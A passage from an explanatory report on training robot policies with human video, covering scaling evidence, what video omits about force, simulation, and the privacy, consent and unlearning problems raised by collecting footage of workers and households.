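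The model then trained on a much smaller set of matched recordings to learn how human movements correspond to the robot's. The set contained about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, with people and a robot doing the same 344 kinds of tabletop task in front of identically placed cameras. The people wore motion-capture gloves, so the software did not have to estimate their hand poses from images.

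Finally, the team trained the model on each task it would perform, usually with 100 teleoperated demonstrations. The tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

The fully trained policy improved average success by 54% over the same design without pretraining. Zheng and colleagues tested whether it could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It folded a shirt successfully 88% of the time and unscrewed water bottles 55% of the time, while models trained without the large video collection or without the matched recordings failed. The matched recordings included neither task, though they did include folding other things.

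The team trained each policy twice and usually ran each version only 10 times per task, for a total of 20 attempts. A policy that succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate between 46% and 88%. A jump from failure to 88% is too large to attribute to chance, but a gap of 10 points between two policies would be weak evidence that one is better. The paper also gives two different trial counts for the bottle-cap task, 16 and 12.

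How the team represented hands also affected the results. Policies pretrained only on wrist movements often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. Adding fingertip positions helped with some tasks, but small errors in those positions could produce impossible finger poses on the robot. Joint angles gave the most consistent results.

### A law fitted to five points

To find out how much the amount of video mattered, Zheng and colleagues trained versions of the model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. They then measured each version's error in predicting hand movements in videos it had not seen. The errors fell almost exactly on the curve

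$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

where $L$ is the average squared error and $D$ is the amount of video. The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the formula would then predict a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared quantity. It makes sense if $D$ is in thousands of hours. The error is then 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, and every doubling of the data removes about 0.002.

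The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.9983, meaning the curve accounts for 99.83% of the variation among the points, but it has two adjustable parameters and only five points to match. The curve also reaches zero at roughly 3 million hours, so the actual trend has to flatten out before then. Zheng and colleagues do not extend the curve beyond their data.

In a separate comparison without the matched recordings, the robot's average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The score gives credit for partly finished tasks. Because predicting human hands well is useful only if it helps a robot, this measure of what the robot did is better evidence for the method than the near-perfect curve.

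### How much robot data the method still needs

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, had studied a different approach two months earlier. Kareer and colleagues added only three to five hours of human video per task to the training of π0.5, a model that already had extensive robot experience. In one test, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them into two cartons by colour.

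| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The company describes this as roughly a twofold improvement. That is accurate for the spice rack and the dresser, but the average of these four figures rises from about 42% to 66%, a relative gain of a little over half.

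Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that human video helped more as the earlier robot data became more diverse. The researchers repeated the experiment with models that had seen different shares of the company's robot data. On the egg task, policies without human video stopped improving after about 60% of the robot data, while policies with it kept improving. The researchers also plotted the numbers that the models computed internally from images of people and robots. In models with little robot experience, the two kinds of image formed separate clusters, and with more diverse experience the clusters overlapped. This suggests that a model has to learn what different bodies have in common before it can learn from a person, although the plots show only that the overlap and the benefit increased together.

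Zheng and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their model learned from human video before it had seen any robot data. The amount of video probably explains the difference. A few hours can add one new fact, such as which eggs go where, to a policy that can already handle eggs, while twenty thousand hours can teach a good deal about handling objects in general. The model still needs some robot data to turn that general knowledge into movements of its own body.

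### Human video against robot data

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) pretrained one version of a world-action model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. On new recordings of those 15 tasks, the two versions predicted the robot's actions about equally well. On 25 other tasks, the version pretrained on human video had an error of 0.0204, about 20% lower than the other version's 0.0254. Increasing the robot pretraining data from 100 to 5,000 hours had not reduced the error on these unfamiliar tasks.

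The study's abstract reports gains of 52.5% and 90% in real-world success over a model with no such pretraining. Success rose from 40.0% to 92.5% with familiar objects and from 0% to 90.0% with unfamiliar ones. These tests did not include the model pretrained on robot data, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

*Open-HumanWAM*, a later paper from the same group, repeated the comparison with policies that had to carry out 50 simulated tasks. With 100 hours of pretraining, robot data had a slight advantage in unfamiliar scenes. With 5,000 hours, human video led 27.6% to 22.4% in the hardest test, which changed the background, clutter, lighting and table height. Human video also did better with 1,000 hours than robot data did with 5,000.

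Comparing equal hours of human video and robot data favours the human video, because people work faster than robots. In *HumanScale*, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 recordings, while 100 hours of robot data contained about 8,000. The robot data also came from a limited range of scenes and tasks, so the experiments do not show that human video would beat equally varied robot data.

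Variety seems to matter in its own right. *Open-HumanWAM* started with two 100-hour sets of human video, one covering 62 tasks and the other 2,288, and enlarged both in steps until they became the same 5,000-hour set. Performance rose more steeply in the series that began with 62 tasks. Since both series ended with the same data, this implies that the 62-task set started roughly 8 points lower than the 2,288-task set in tests with new backgrounds.

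Cost is the sensible comparison for a buyer, and human video is clearly cheaper for the early part of training. It can also reduce the number of robot demonstrations a developer needs later. In simulated rooms with new backgrounds, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video did better after five demonstrations per task than one without pretraining did after 50.

### Up to a million hours

The open collection released with *Open-HumanWAM* contains 50,000 hours of human video, mostly from the internet. Pretraining on all of it, rather than on 100 hours, doubled the success rate in the hardest simulated test. It made almost no difference in the setting where the demonstrations had been recorded, where success was already between 87% and 89%. On a real robot, human video raised success from 57.5% to 87.5% in familiar conditions and helped even more in unfamiliar ones. When the researchers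 changed the tablecloth or the lighting, the pretrained policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, while the one without human video succeeded once.

Dyna Robotics used twenty times as much video for its DYNA-2 model and says it sees a path to 10 million hours. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* summarises the company's technical report. Dyna trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours, then gave each some robot training on 14 tasks. Their average scores were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% respectively.

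| Study | Human video compared | Measure | Least video | Most video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanScale* | 100 to 5,000 hours | Error on unfamiliar tasks | 0.0234 | 0.0204 |
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Score on real robots | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 50,000 hours | Success in the hardest simulated test | 21.5% | 42.9% |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1 million hours | Score on real robots | 20% | 53% |

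All four models improve with more video, but their tests differ too much to compare the models. Further progress could take a lot more video, since the last 900,000 hours raised DYNA-2's average by 8 points.

An average can hide sudden changes in single tasks. DYNA-2 failed every time to turn a key in a lockbox when trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time when trained on a million. The three results up to 100,000 hours gave no reason to expect this. A smooth scaling law therefore gives developers little warning of which new abilities the next model will have.

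Dyna designed and scored these tests itself and has not released the model, code or data. A partial check is possible because 27 of the 39 tasks in another Dyna test come from a public dataset. The Chinese retailer JD also reports that its robot model kept improving with more human video, up to about 53,000 hours, but it has not released its model either.

### Better aim, but not better fingers

Most of these studies report a single score for the whole movement, but Yuan and colleagues measured wrist position, wrist rotation and finger pose separately. They trained a VLA and a WAM on between 1% and 100% of their 1,850 hours of human video, and kept the amount of robot training the same.

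With 100 times as much human video, the squared error in wrist position on real-robot recordings fell by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the WAM. Because the errors are squared, the typical distance shrinks by less, for example from 5 centimetres to about 4.5. In simulated kitchens, the squared error fell by 14.6% for the VLA and 9.6% for the WAM. Wrist rotation and finger pose did not improve consistently.

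Yuan and colleagues suggest two causes. Errors in estimating hand poses from video are small compared with a reach across a table, but can be as large as the finger adjustments the model is supposed to learn. Human and robot hands also differ most during contact, when a small change in angle can change which part of the finger touches the object.

The success rate in the simulated kitchens rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the WAM. That is 13 and 14 more successes in 240 attempts. Chance alone could produce either difference, though the improvement in both models is somewhat reassuring.

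These results do not refute Zheng and colleagues, who used more than ten times as much video and did see better performance on tasks that depend on fingers. Yuan and colleagues also represented hands by their fingertips, which had worked less reliably than joint angles in Nvidia's tests. But Nvidia's scaling law combines wrist and finger errors, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the fingers.

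The WAM was more accurate overall, but the VLA gained more from additional human video. As the data grew, the VLA's internal representations of human and robot images became more alike, while the WAM's did not. Yuan and colleagues suspect that a WAM has to distinguish human hands from robotic ones because it must predict the next images as well as the next action.

That extra task can also be an advantage, because learning it requires no estimates of hand movement. *Ego4WAM* (2026) found that training on 15,000 hours of video in this way improved a robot policy. Other evidence suggests that hand movements are still worth estimating. In one *Open-HumanWAM* experiment with 1,000 hours of video, the success rate on the hardest test was 3.6% when the model learned only from images and 16.3% when half the footage also had hand-movement data.

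### What video leaves out

Pressing hard and pressing gently can look the same on camera. To lift a cup of mass $m$ between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity and $\mu$ measures how well the fingers grip the surface. A 300-gram cup needs about 3 newtons per finger if $\mu$ is 0.5. If soap reduces $\mu$ to 0.2, it needs more than 7. The person feels the cup start to slip and squeezes harder, but the video may show no visible change. Even Nvidia's motion-capture gloves recorded the pose of the hand and not how hard it pressed.

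Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, measured a related weakness. They trained models to predict video of a person handling objects, given the first image and the person's body movements. They scored each prediction by how closely the outlines of the hands and objects overlapped with those in the real video. A perfect overlap would score 1, but errors in tracing the outlines limit the achievable score to about 0.9.

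The models learned to depict hands well but remained poor at depicting objects. In one example, a model placed two hands almost exactly right, but the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout. To study objects separately, the researchers gave the model a moving drawing of the person's skeleton, so it no longer had to work out where the hands would go. With 30,000 hours of training video, its score for objects was 0.527, and the trend pointed to a limit of about 0.565, compared with about 0.80 for hands.

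A model four times as large raised the limit for objects by 0.034. At that rate, matching the score for hands would take six more fourfold increases, or about 4,000 times as many parameters. Changing the training to focus on moving objects raised the score at 30,000 hours to 0.546. Dong and colleagues note that an object's weight, stiffness and friction aren't visible to the model, and that the hand usually covers the point of contact.

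This is strong evidence against using such a model in place of the real world, for example to test whether a robot would drop a glass. It is weaker evidence against robot policies trained on human video. A policy receives new images as it works, so it can correct a mistake that a long prediction would carry forward. Policies also usually train on some robot data, which can contain traces of force, as ALOHA's recordings do. Nvidia's policy learned to unscrew caps and operate a syringe after 100 robot demonstrations, so missing force data does not rule out delicate work. Some developers now record touch too, and *Open-HumanWAM* cites Being-H0.8, which learns from both touch and video.

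### The case for simulation

Unlike video, a simulator provides the forces, because it calculates them. It can also reset a scene instantly, simulate breakages without damaging real objects, and produce training data without filming anyone. Its data includes the robot's exact actions, so developers don't have to estimate hand poses or adapt human movements to a robot's body.

The calculated forces may be wrong. topicqueue describes GAUGE, a test that compared three physics simulators (Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton) with measurements of real objects across 14 kinds of task. No simulator was accurate in all of them. The largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that simulated data alone cannot prepare a robot for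 the complexity of the physical world. They have a stake in the argument because their company has built its models on real recordings, but the GAUGE results are consistent with it.

Dong and colleagues consider simulators and learned models complementary, since simulators represent contact and force explicitly while learned models can pick up behaviour that is hard to write as equations. This seems right for rigid objects such as cups, where a simulator can supply much of what a camera misses. But both methods handle cloth and other soft things badly, so recordings from real robots remain hard to replace for those.

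Much of the best-controlled evidence for human video as training data comes from simulators. Yuan and colleagues' success rates, and most of those in *Open-HumanWAM*, come from simulated robots. If a simulator gets friction wrong, a policy with a poor sense of force may score better there than it would in the real world. Dong and colleagues saw a similar effect with a simulated humanoid, where their models' scores for objects rose to between 0.70 and 0.79. They attribute the rise to the large, rigid objects in that simulation.

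### What these policies learn about people

A model pretrained on human video predicts what people do, in the sense of prediction used earlier. Nvidia tested how closely its model could forecast people's hand movements in videos it had not been trained on. The model learns how people usually reach for, grip and turn things, and in what order.

A policy trained on video of people does not learn the reasons for their actions. The egg-sorting videos taught a policy to put eggs of different colours in different cartons. The person might have been sorting them because one colour sells for more, because two customers had ordered different colours, or because a researcher asked for it. The recordings would look the same in each case, but the reason matters once one carton is full. Someone sorting by price will fetch another carton, while someone who only wants the eggs put away will use the free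 space in the other one.

Captions add little, because they mostly describe what is already visible. In *EgoStudy* and in much of *Open-HumanWAM*'s data, the captions were written by AI models, which can only guess at a person's motives. One of the *Open-HumanWAM* policies lets a user supply a goal without words, as a picture of the desired result, but the policy does not infer that goal from anyone's behaviour.

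A VLA may still contain some knowledge of why people sort eggs, because the image-and-text model inside it learned from human writing. The success rates reported here don't measure whether the robot uses that knowledge. A test would have to show two policies the same hand movements made for different reasons, then change the situation so that those reasons called for different actions.

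## Who is filmed and who sees the footage, 2022 to 2026

Before developers train a model on footage of people, labellers and reviewers usually watch some of it. Between 2022 and 2026, journalists reported that workers for iRobot, Tesla and Meta had seen or shared intimate recordings from the companies' products.

### From a device to a stranger's screen

iRobot makes the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. To improve the software that recognises obstacles, the company lent test versions with cameras to volunteers, and the robots filmed their homes while cleaning. Eileen Guo, who investigated the case for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace that the images went from testers' homes to iRobot's servers, and from there to contractors such as Scale AI, a San Francisco company that labels data. HotHardware puts the number that Scale AI received at over two million. In 2020 gig workers in Venezuela,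 who were labelling some of these images, posted at least 15 of them in online groups where they discussed their work. One showed a woman on the toilet.

iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI soon after the magazine asked about the images in autumn 2022. The company said they came from paid testers and employees who had signed consent agreements, and not from customers. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examines those agreements. The main one said that iRobot might use images for "machine learning and object detection", but it did not mention that people would look at them. It also promised that iRobot would vet its contractors and bind them to strict confidentiality. iRobot replied that tests meant to collect images for labelling had more specific terms. It notified the people in the 15 images, but the testers who contacted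 the magazine had heard nothing.

Not all of them felt misled about the filming. Igor, who works in IT at a bank, understood that someone would label his videos, and he thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly. But he objected to a system that let a contractor export the videos.

Tesla's own staff were among those who saw footage from its customers' cars. The cars have cameras that assist with driving, and data labellers identify objects in the images (Asia Financial, *Tesla Workers Shared Images Recorded by Customers’ Cars*). In April 2023 Reuters reported, after interviewing nine former employees, that groups of staff had shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system. This went on between 2019 and 2022, according to The National's *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023). Mollman's *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy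 violations* (2023) mentions recordings from inside garages and one of a naked man approaching a car.

A former employee said some recordings seemed to come from cars that were parked and switched off. Tesla used to receive such video if owners agreed, but Latin Times reports that it had since stopped. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. US senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to ask why Tesla's safeguards had failed and whether executives had known about the sharing.

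Meta's smart glasses have a camera and an AI assistant. When a wearer says "Hey Meta" and asks about something in view, the glasses capture an image and send it to Meta's servers. They can also mistake ordinary speech for the wake phrase and, as UploadVR explains, capture an image the wearer did not want. Meta sent some of this material to Sama, a contractor whose workers in Nairobi labelled it and checked the assistant's answers.

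In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, published interviews with these workers, who had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026) retells one account of a man who left his glasses on a bedside table, where they filmed his wife undressing.

Meta sold seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. If each pair falsely detected the wake phrase just once a month and captured one image, they would produce about 230,000 unwanted images a day. Reviewers would see only some of them. One California owner says his glasses activated by mistake twice a day.

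Meta paused its work with Sama and ended the contract less than two months after the articles appeared. Sama said that 1,108 people would lose their jobs. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama told the BBC, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished, that Meta had never notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement believes Meta ended the contract because workers had spoken out. Meta has not addressed that allegation.

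In September 2026, Meta made a more useful change by letting wearers opt out. According to Engadget's *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*, Meta uses an opted-out wearer's image to answer the question, then discards it without training on it or showing it to a reviewer. The setting does not cover voice recordings, and wearers are opted in by default. *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (Bell, 2026) explains how to change it.

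iRobot and Meta both dropped the contractor whose workers had seen the images. This keeps new images away from those workers, but someone else may be looking at them instead. Only Meta's opt-out reduces the number of images that anyone sees.

### The market for filmed work

People who film their chores for money at least know that they are wearing a camera. By 2026 several companies were buying or selling such footage on a large scale. Yang reports that in April Micro1 had about 4,000 people filming in 71 countries and expected at least 10 hours of video a week from each. In August the humanoid robot company Figure launched Index, an app that pays people to film housework and everyday jobs. According to Exame (2026), by 3 September people in 108 countries had uploaded 16 million videos and Figure had paid out $15 million, which averages about 94 cents a video.

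According to Shao, Memories.ai recorded its first million hours in a month and aims to have more than 10 million by March 2027. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) reports that China has announced at least 60 robot training centres and that the industry there is recruiting large numbers of people to record data. Awign, an Indian company with a network of 1.5 million gig workers, records more than 1,000 hours a day, according to Kava in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*.

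| Company | Date | Approximate hours of video a month |
|---|---|---|
| Awign | 2026 | 30,000 |
| Micro1 | April 2026 | 160,000 |
| Memories.ai | November 2026 | 1 million |
| Figure | September 2026 | 1.3 million |

These are the companies' own figures, converted to months where necessary. The one for Figure assumes that Index processes 30 minutes of video every second, day and night.

Investors expect the trade to grow much larger. Kava cites an estimate by the investment firm Stellaris Venture Partners that robotics laboratories will need at least 100 million hours of such video, and perhaps as many as 1 billion, within about three years. One projection puts their spending on this video at more than $1.5 billion over three years. A budget of $1.5 billion works out to $15 an hour for 100 million hours, but only $1.50 an hour for 1 billion. The lowest wage that Yang reports for this work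 is $5 an hour. Filming factory workers can avoid that cost, because another employer already pays them.

### Cameras in two garment factories

In late March and early April 2026, workers at two garment factories near Delhi had to wear head cameras for two weeks. The cameras came from Egolab.AI, a startup that two Indian teenagers had founded in January. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 of the workers. One factory belongs to Pearl Apparel, which employs 500 to 600 people. The other belongs to Pearl Global Industries, an unconnected company that employs more than 30,000 people and supplies brands such as Zara and Gap.

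The workers heard several explanations for the cameras. Human resources staff at Pearl Apparel told them that clients would see the quality of their work and place more orders, which would raise everyone's pay. A manager in the same department said senior management had not shared the real purpose, so the manager had told workers the video would train future employees. At Pearl Global, a supervisor told Sonu Kumar, a tailor, that the camera was for "training", without saying who or what would be trained. Kumar said he would have preferred not to wear it if he had known it was for a robot.

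Ankush Yadav, a tailor at Pearl Apparel, and his friends suspected that the video was for AI. They prised open the cameras, took out the memory cards and put them into their phones. They found three-minute clips showing their hands and their work, with sound. "They could listen to everything we said," Yadav recalled.

Workers at both factories received a carton of mango drink in return for the recordings. Kumar's regular salary at the time was 15,108 rupees a month, or about £115.

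The cameras grew hot and gave people headaches. When supervisors would not let them stop, workers quietly took the cameras off or kept taking them off and putting them back on to spoil the footage. A manager at Pearl Apparel said that nobody wore one for a full eight-hour shift and that senior management phoned to ask why.

Meanwhile, strikes over wages were spreading through the area. One morning more than a thousand Pearl Global workers refused to enter the factory, and went back only after the company agreed to pay the new minimum wage. The recording stopped at both factories a day or two later. The workers' refusal to cooperate with the recording probably helped to end it, since it was ruining the footage, but the strikes make it hard to tell how much.

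In its sales presentation, the startup Egolab offered factories free reports on how workers spent their time, in exchange for the footage. A sample report listed 51% of idle time as socialising and described people gathering near the wearer of one camera. The Indian Express suggests that such monitoring could be why many Indian factories agree to these deals. Egolab also said in the presentation that workers volunteered and could withdraw at any time, which contradicts the workers' accounts. Egolab, the two factory companies and Build AI, the American startup that bought Egolab, did not respond to questions about this.

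In May 2026 India's IT ministry began investigating another company, Human Archive, which puts camera headsets on gig workers in India. The OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* says the inquiry concerns consent and data privacy. The ministry does not appear to have published any findings.

### Vendors who took the money

Some workers agreed to record their work even though they knew what the footage was for. In May, representatives of Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company, asked vendors at a market in Bengaluru to wear a phone on a headband while they worked. The representatives explained that the video would train robots, and told several vendors that such robots might eventually do their jobs.

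Sushmitha, a tailor who owns a shop there, agreed. When asked whether she was comfortable with it, she told Kava, "Doesn't feel okay. But we are getting paid for it now". Instawork offered 300 rupees an hour for five hours a day. At that rate, ten days of filming would pay about as much as Kumar earned in a month. The vendors could keep running their shops during filming.

The rate soon fell to 200 rupees an hour for most of them, and some heard that it had dropped further. They had no written contract. Instawork said that rates vary with time and location, and that contributors review them before accepting work. It also said that people can withdraw and ask it to delete their data, but none of the vendors Kava spoke to had heard of this.

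Clifton Rosario, a trade union leader, argues that the vendors' agreement does not make the arrangement legitimate. He cites a 1982 judgment of India's Supreme Court, which held that poverty can force people to work just as physical compulsion can. However, that judgment concerned labourers paid less than the minimum wage, and the vendors were paid much more than that. Kumar's raised salary of 18,500 rupees a month comes to about 90 rupees an hour if he works 26 eight-hour days. That is less than half the hourly rate most vendors received for filming.

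If such work were banned because the vendors need the money, they would earn less. Rosario's objections to the lack of written terms and full disclosure are more convincing, because Instawork could fix both without taking away anyone's income.

### Who was in a position to agree

Fair pay would not have solved the problem in the garment factories, because the people asking for the recordings also controlled the workers' jobs. Veena Devi, who works at Pearl Apparel, kept taking off her camera because it hurt her head, and her supervisor kept telling her to put it back on. A worker in that position may agree to be recorded because arguing seems worse. Workers could refuse more easily if they were asked for consent away from their supervisors and their employer wasn't told who had refused. But an employer that receives productivity reports would soon notice who was missing from them.

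The person wearing the camera also cannot consent for everyone it films. The cameras in Bengaluru recorded customers handing over money, and a camera at home records whoever else lives there. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, criticised iRobot for relying on one tester's consent for a whole household. iRobot's agreement encouraged testers to keep children out of any space where the robot was working, which would be hard for several weeks in a family home.

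Bystanders can object only if they notice the camera. Meta's glasses have a small light that comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video. Meta says it does not train its AI models on the ordinary photos and videos that wearers take for themselves. According to Biometric Update's *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters*, the light on newer glasses stays off when the wearer asks the AI assistant about something in view. The light therefore doesn't warn bystanders about images that Meta may use for training and show to reviewers.

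More than 70 people are suing Meta over the glasses (Los Angeles Times, *Meta glasses captured and shared intimate images without users’ consent, lawsuit claims*, 2026). Around the end of August 2026, their lawyers added bystanders to the proposed class action (Harrison Dupré, *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, 2026). Meta disputes the allegations and says it filters identifying information out of the data. Only the wearer can use Meta's opt-out, so it does not help bystanders.

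Even people who agree to be recorded may not know what they are agreeing to. Memories.ai says it sells to three of the top five AI laboratories, but confidentiality agreements prevent it from naming them. Contributors therefore cannot find out which models will be trained on footage of their kitchens. Footage can also pass to a new owner when a company is sold, and Build AI bought Egolab at about the time of the factory trials. People who consent to every future use by every future owner learn little about what will happen to their footage. Companies could instead ask for consent again before selling to a new kind of buyer, but they would have to stay in touch with thousands of contributors.

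### How well the usual protections work

Blurring faces is the most common protection, and it removes information that a robot learning to wash cups does not need. Meta blurs faces before labellers see the images, but some workers in Nairobi said faces remained visible. A former Meta employee blamed difficult lighting, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. If software correctly blurs a face in 99% of images, it will still miss about 18 of the 1,800 images in a one-minute video of that face, and one may be enough to recognise the person.

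Even perfect face blurring would leave the rest of the scene visible, including a person's naked body or a bathroom that a relative could recognise. People can also be identifiable from their movements, as research on virtual-reality players found. Developers can't remove the hands or the objects, because they paid for footage of them.

Egolab says it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. The clips Yadav found were still in the camera, so they don't disprove this, but they show that anyone who handled the memory cards could have listened to the workers' conversations. Blurring and muting inside the camera would prevent that, though it would use more battery power and might make the camera hotter on the wearer's head.

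Written payment terms would have protected the Bengaluru vendors from sudden pay cuts. They do little for privacy, since the money goes to the person wearing the camera and not to the people who walk past. A single payment also gives contributors no share of what the footage earns later, a concern The Indian Express raises, but a fair share would be hard to calculate. A contributor who films 40 hours, about a month's work for Micro1, supplies 0.004% of a million-hour collection. If contributors split $10 million by the hour, that person would receive $400. This would be a worthwhile bonus for many contributors, but an hourly split doesn't account for how useful each recording was.

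Audits can check whether a company keeps its promises, but an auditor who watches a random sample of footage needs a large sample to find rare problems. If one clip in 1,000 shows somebody undressed, a sample of 300 clips will miss the problem about 74% of the time. The auditor would need about 3,000 clips for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the same rate, a collection of 16 million videos would contain 16,000 such clips. The auditor is also another viewer, so it makes sense to start with records of who opened or exported each clip. Such records might have exposed the sharing at iRobot's contractor and at Tesla if somebody had checked them.

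Companies also rely on secrecy. Sama's workers signed extensive confidentiality agreements, and the company banned personal phones and put cameras in its offices. A phone ban makes it harder for workers to leak images, as workers in Venezuela did. But the public learned about the practices at Tesla and Meta because current and former workers talked to journalists. An agreement that stops workers from sharing a customer's image should still let them report that they are seeing such images.

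Of these protections, withdrawal depends most on the others. A person has to know that the right exists, which the Bengaluru vendors did not. The company then has to find their recordings and every copy it has sold. Changing a setting may affect only future data. According to Engadget's *4 Ray-Ban Meta privacy settings you should change before wearing them*, turning off one kind of optional data sharing does not delete what Meta has already collected. The Oxfordshire wristband study offered a better version of this right, a review session where participants could delete photographs.

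### Deleting the recording does not change the model

Even if Instawork and all its customers delete a vendor's video at her request, any model they have already trained on it stays the same. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy organisation NOYB, told the Swedish newspapers that in practice users lose control of their material once a company has fed it into a model.

This follows from how training works. At each step, the computer adjusts the model's numbers $\theta$ to reduce its error on a recording $z_t$:

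$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(z_t;\theta_t)$$

Here $\nabla \ell$ shows how the error changes with each number, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The recording is no longer needed after this step, but the adjustment remains. Engineers cannot simply reverse it later, because every step that followed started from numbers the recording had changed.

In the earlier cup-tilting example, the policy would still tilt the cup by 14 degrees if the fifth person's recording, which showed a 30-degree tilt, were deleted after training. Retraining on the other four recordings would give 10 degrees. Because this policy is a simple average, we can get the same answer without retraining if we multiply 14 by 5, subtract 30 and divide by 4. A neural network has no equally simple formula for removing the effect of one recording.

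Machine unlearning is the search for cheaper ways to get the result of retraining. If $A$ is the training method, $D$ the full dataset and $z$ the data to remove, an unlearning method $U$ should produce a model that is hard to distinguish from one trained without $z$. Researchers often write this as

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, z) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus z) \in S]$$

for any set of outcomes $S$, and require the same with the two sides swapped. The condition resembles differential privacy, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ again means a stronger guarantee. In 2020 Chuan Guo and colleagues gave a method that meets a condition of this kind for linear models, which are far simpler than the networks that control robots.

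Another approach is to organise training so that less of it needs repeating. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. When someone withdraws, engineers retrain only the model that used that person's data. With 20 parts, this takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining every model. But if 20 people withdraw and their data was assigned to parts at random, about 13 of the 20 models will need retraining. Handling requests in batches helps because engineers then retrain each affected model only once per batch.

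Splitting the data could make robots perform worse. Dividing Nvidia's 20,000 hours of human video into 20 parts would leave 1,000 hours for each model. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a robot trained with that amount scored less than half as well as one trained with all the video. Combining the 20 models might recover some of the loss, but averaging their movements could cause collisions, as in the earlier example of two paths round a bottle.

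### What unlearning can prove

Most methods for making large networks unlearn data are approximate. A common one trains the model a little more so that it does worse on the unwanted data but keeps its other abilities. This can hide information instead of removing it. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that language models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose when the unlearning method was designed to preserve their other abilities. This rose to 83% when the researchers rounded the models' weights to four bits each, a standard way to save memory. Engineers may compress a robot's policy in the same way to fit it on the robot's own computer.

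An outsider also can't confirm unlearning by inspecting the finished model. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2021 that training on different datasets can produce almost the same model weights. A company that used a person's data could therefore present a plausible training history that leaves it out. Thudi and colleagues concluded that auditors need to check how the unlearning was done, not just the resulting model.

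The strongest evidence a developer can offer in 2026 is still a verified record of retraining without the person's recordings. Tests of the model's behaviour can expose failed unlearning, but passing them does not prove success. They are even less informative when one person supplied 0.004% of the data. Retraining without that person's data would probably change the robot's success rate by far less than 20 attempts could reveal, so a tester could not tell whether the developer had honoured the request.

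How much this matters to the person depends partly on what the model can output. A policy that outputs only joint movements is unlikely to reveal what somebody's bathroom looks like, but a world-action model also predicts images, so it might reproduce parts of its training video. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered near-copies of about a hundred training images from the image generator Stable Diffusion by targeting pictures that appeared many times in its data. A person who films the same kitchen every day could create similar repetition. Developers can test for such copies before releasing a model, and removing duplicate footage should make them less likely.

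To honour withdrawals, a developer needs to record who supplied each clip and which models trained on it. Allshire and colleagues' operator codes are a simple version of such a record. A leak would be dangerous because the record would link people to footage of their homes. The record would also omit bystanders. To find clips of a particular bystander, the developer might have to run face recognition on its whole collection, which would be impossible if the faces were blurred.

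## Robots that keep learning after they are deployed, 2025 to 2026

Developers can collect training data every day from robots already at work. Cars were the first machines to learn this way in large numbers. Tesla trains its driving software partly on recordings from customers' cars, then updates those cars with the new version. Waymo's robotaxis can send remote staff a request for advice about a confusing scene, such as a blocked lane, while the car's own software stays in control. By 2026 makers of household and factory robots had adopted both practices, and some of their remote operators control the robot's whole body.

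### How a robot learns from its own attempts

A policy that only copied recordings of its own work would also copy its mistakes. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, announced a method for avoiding this problem called RECAP, a name that refers to learning from experience and corrections. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains the method in plain terms, and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues' *π∗0.6* (2026) sets out the mathematics.

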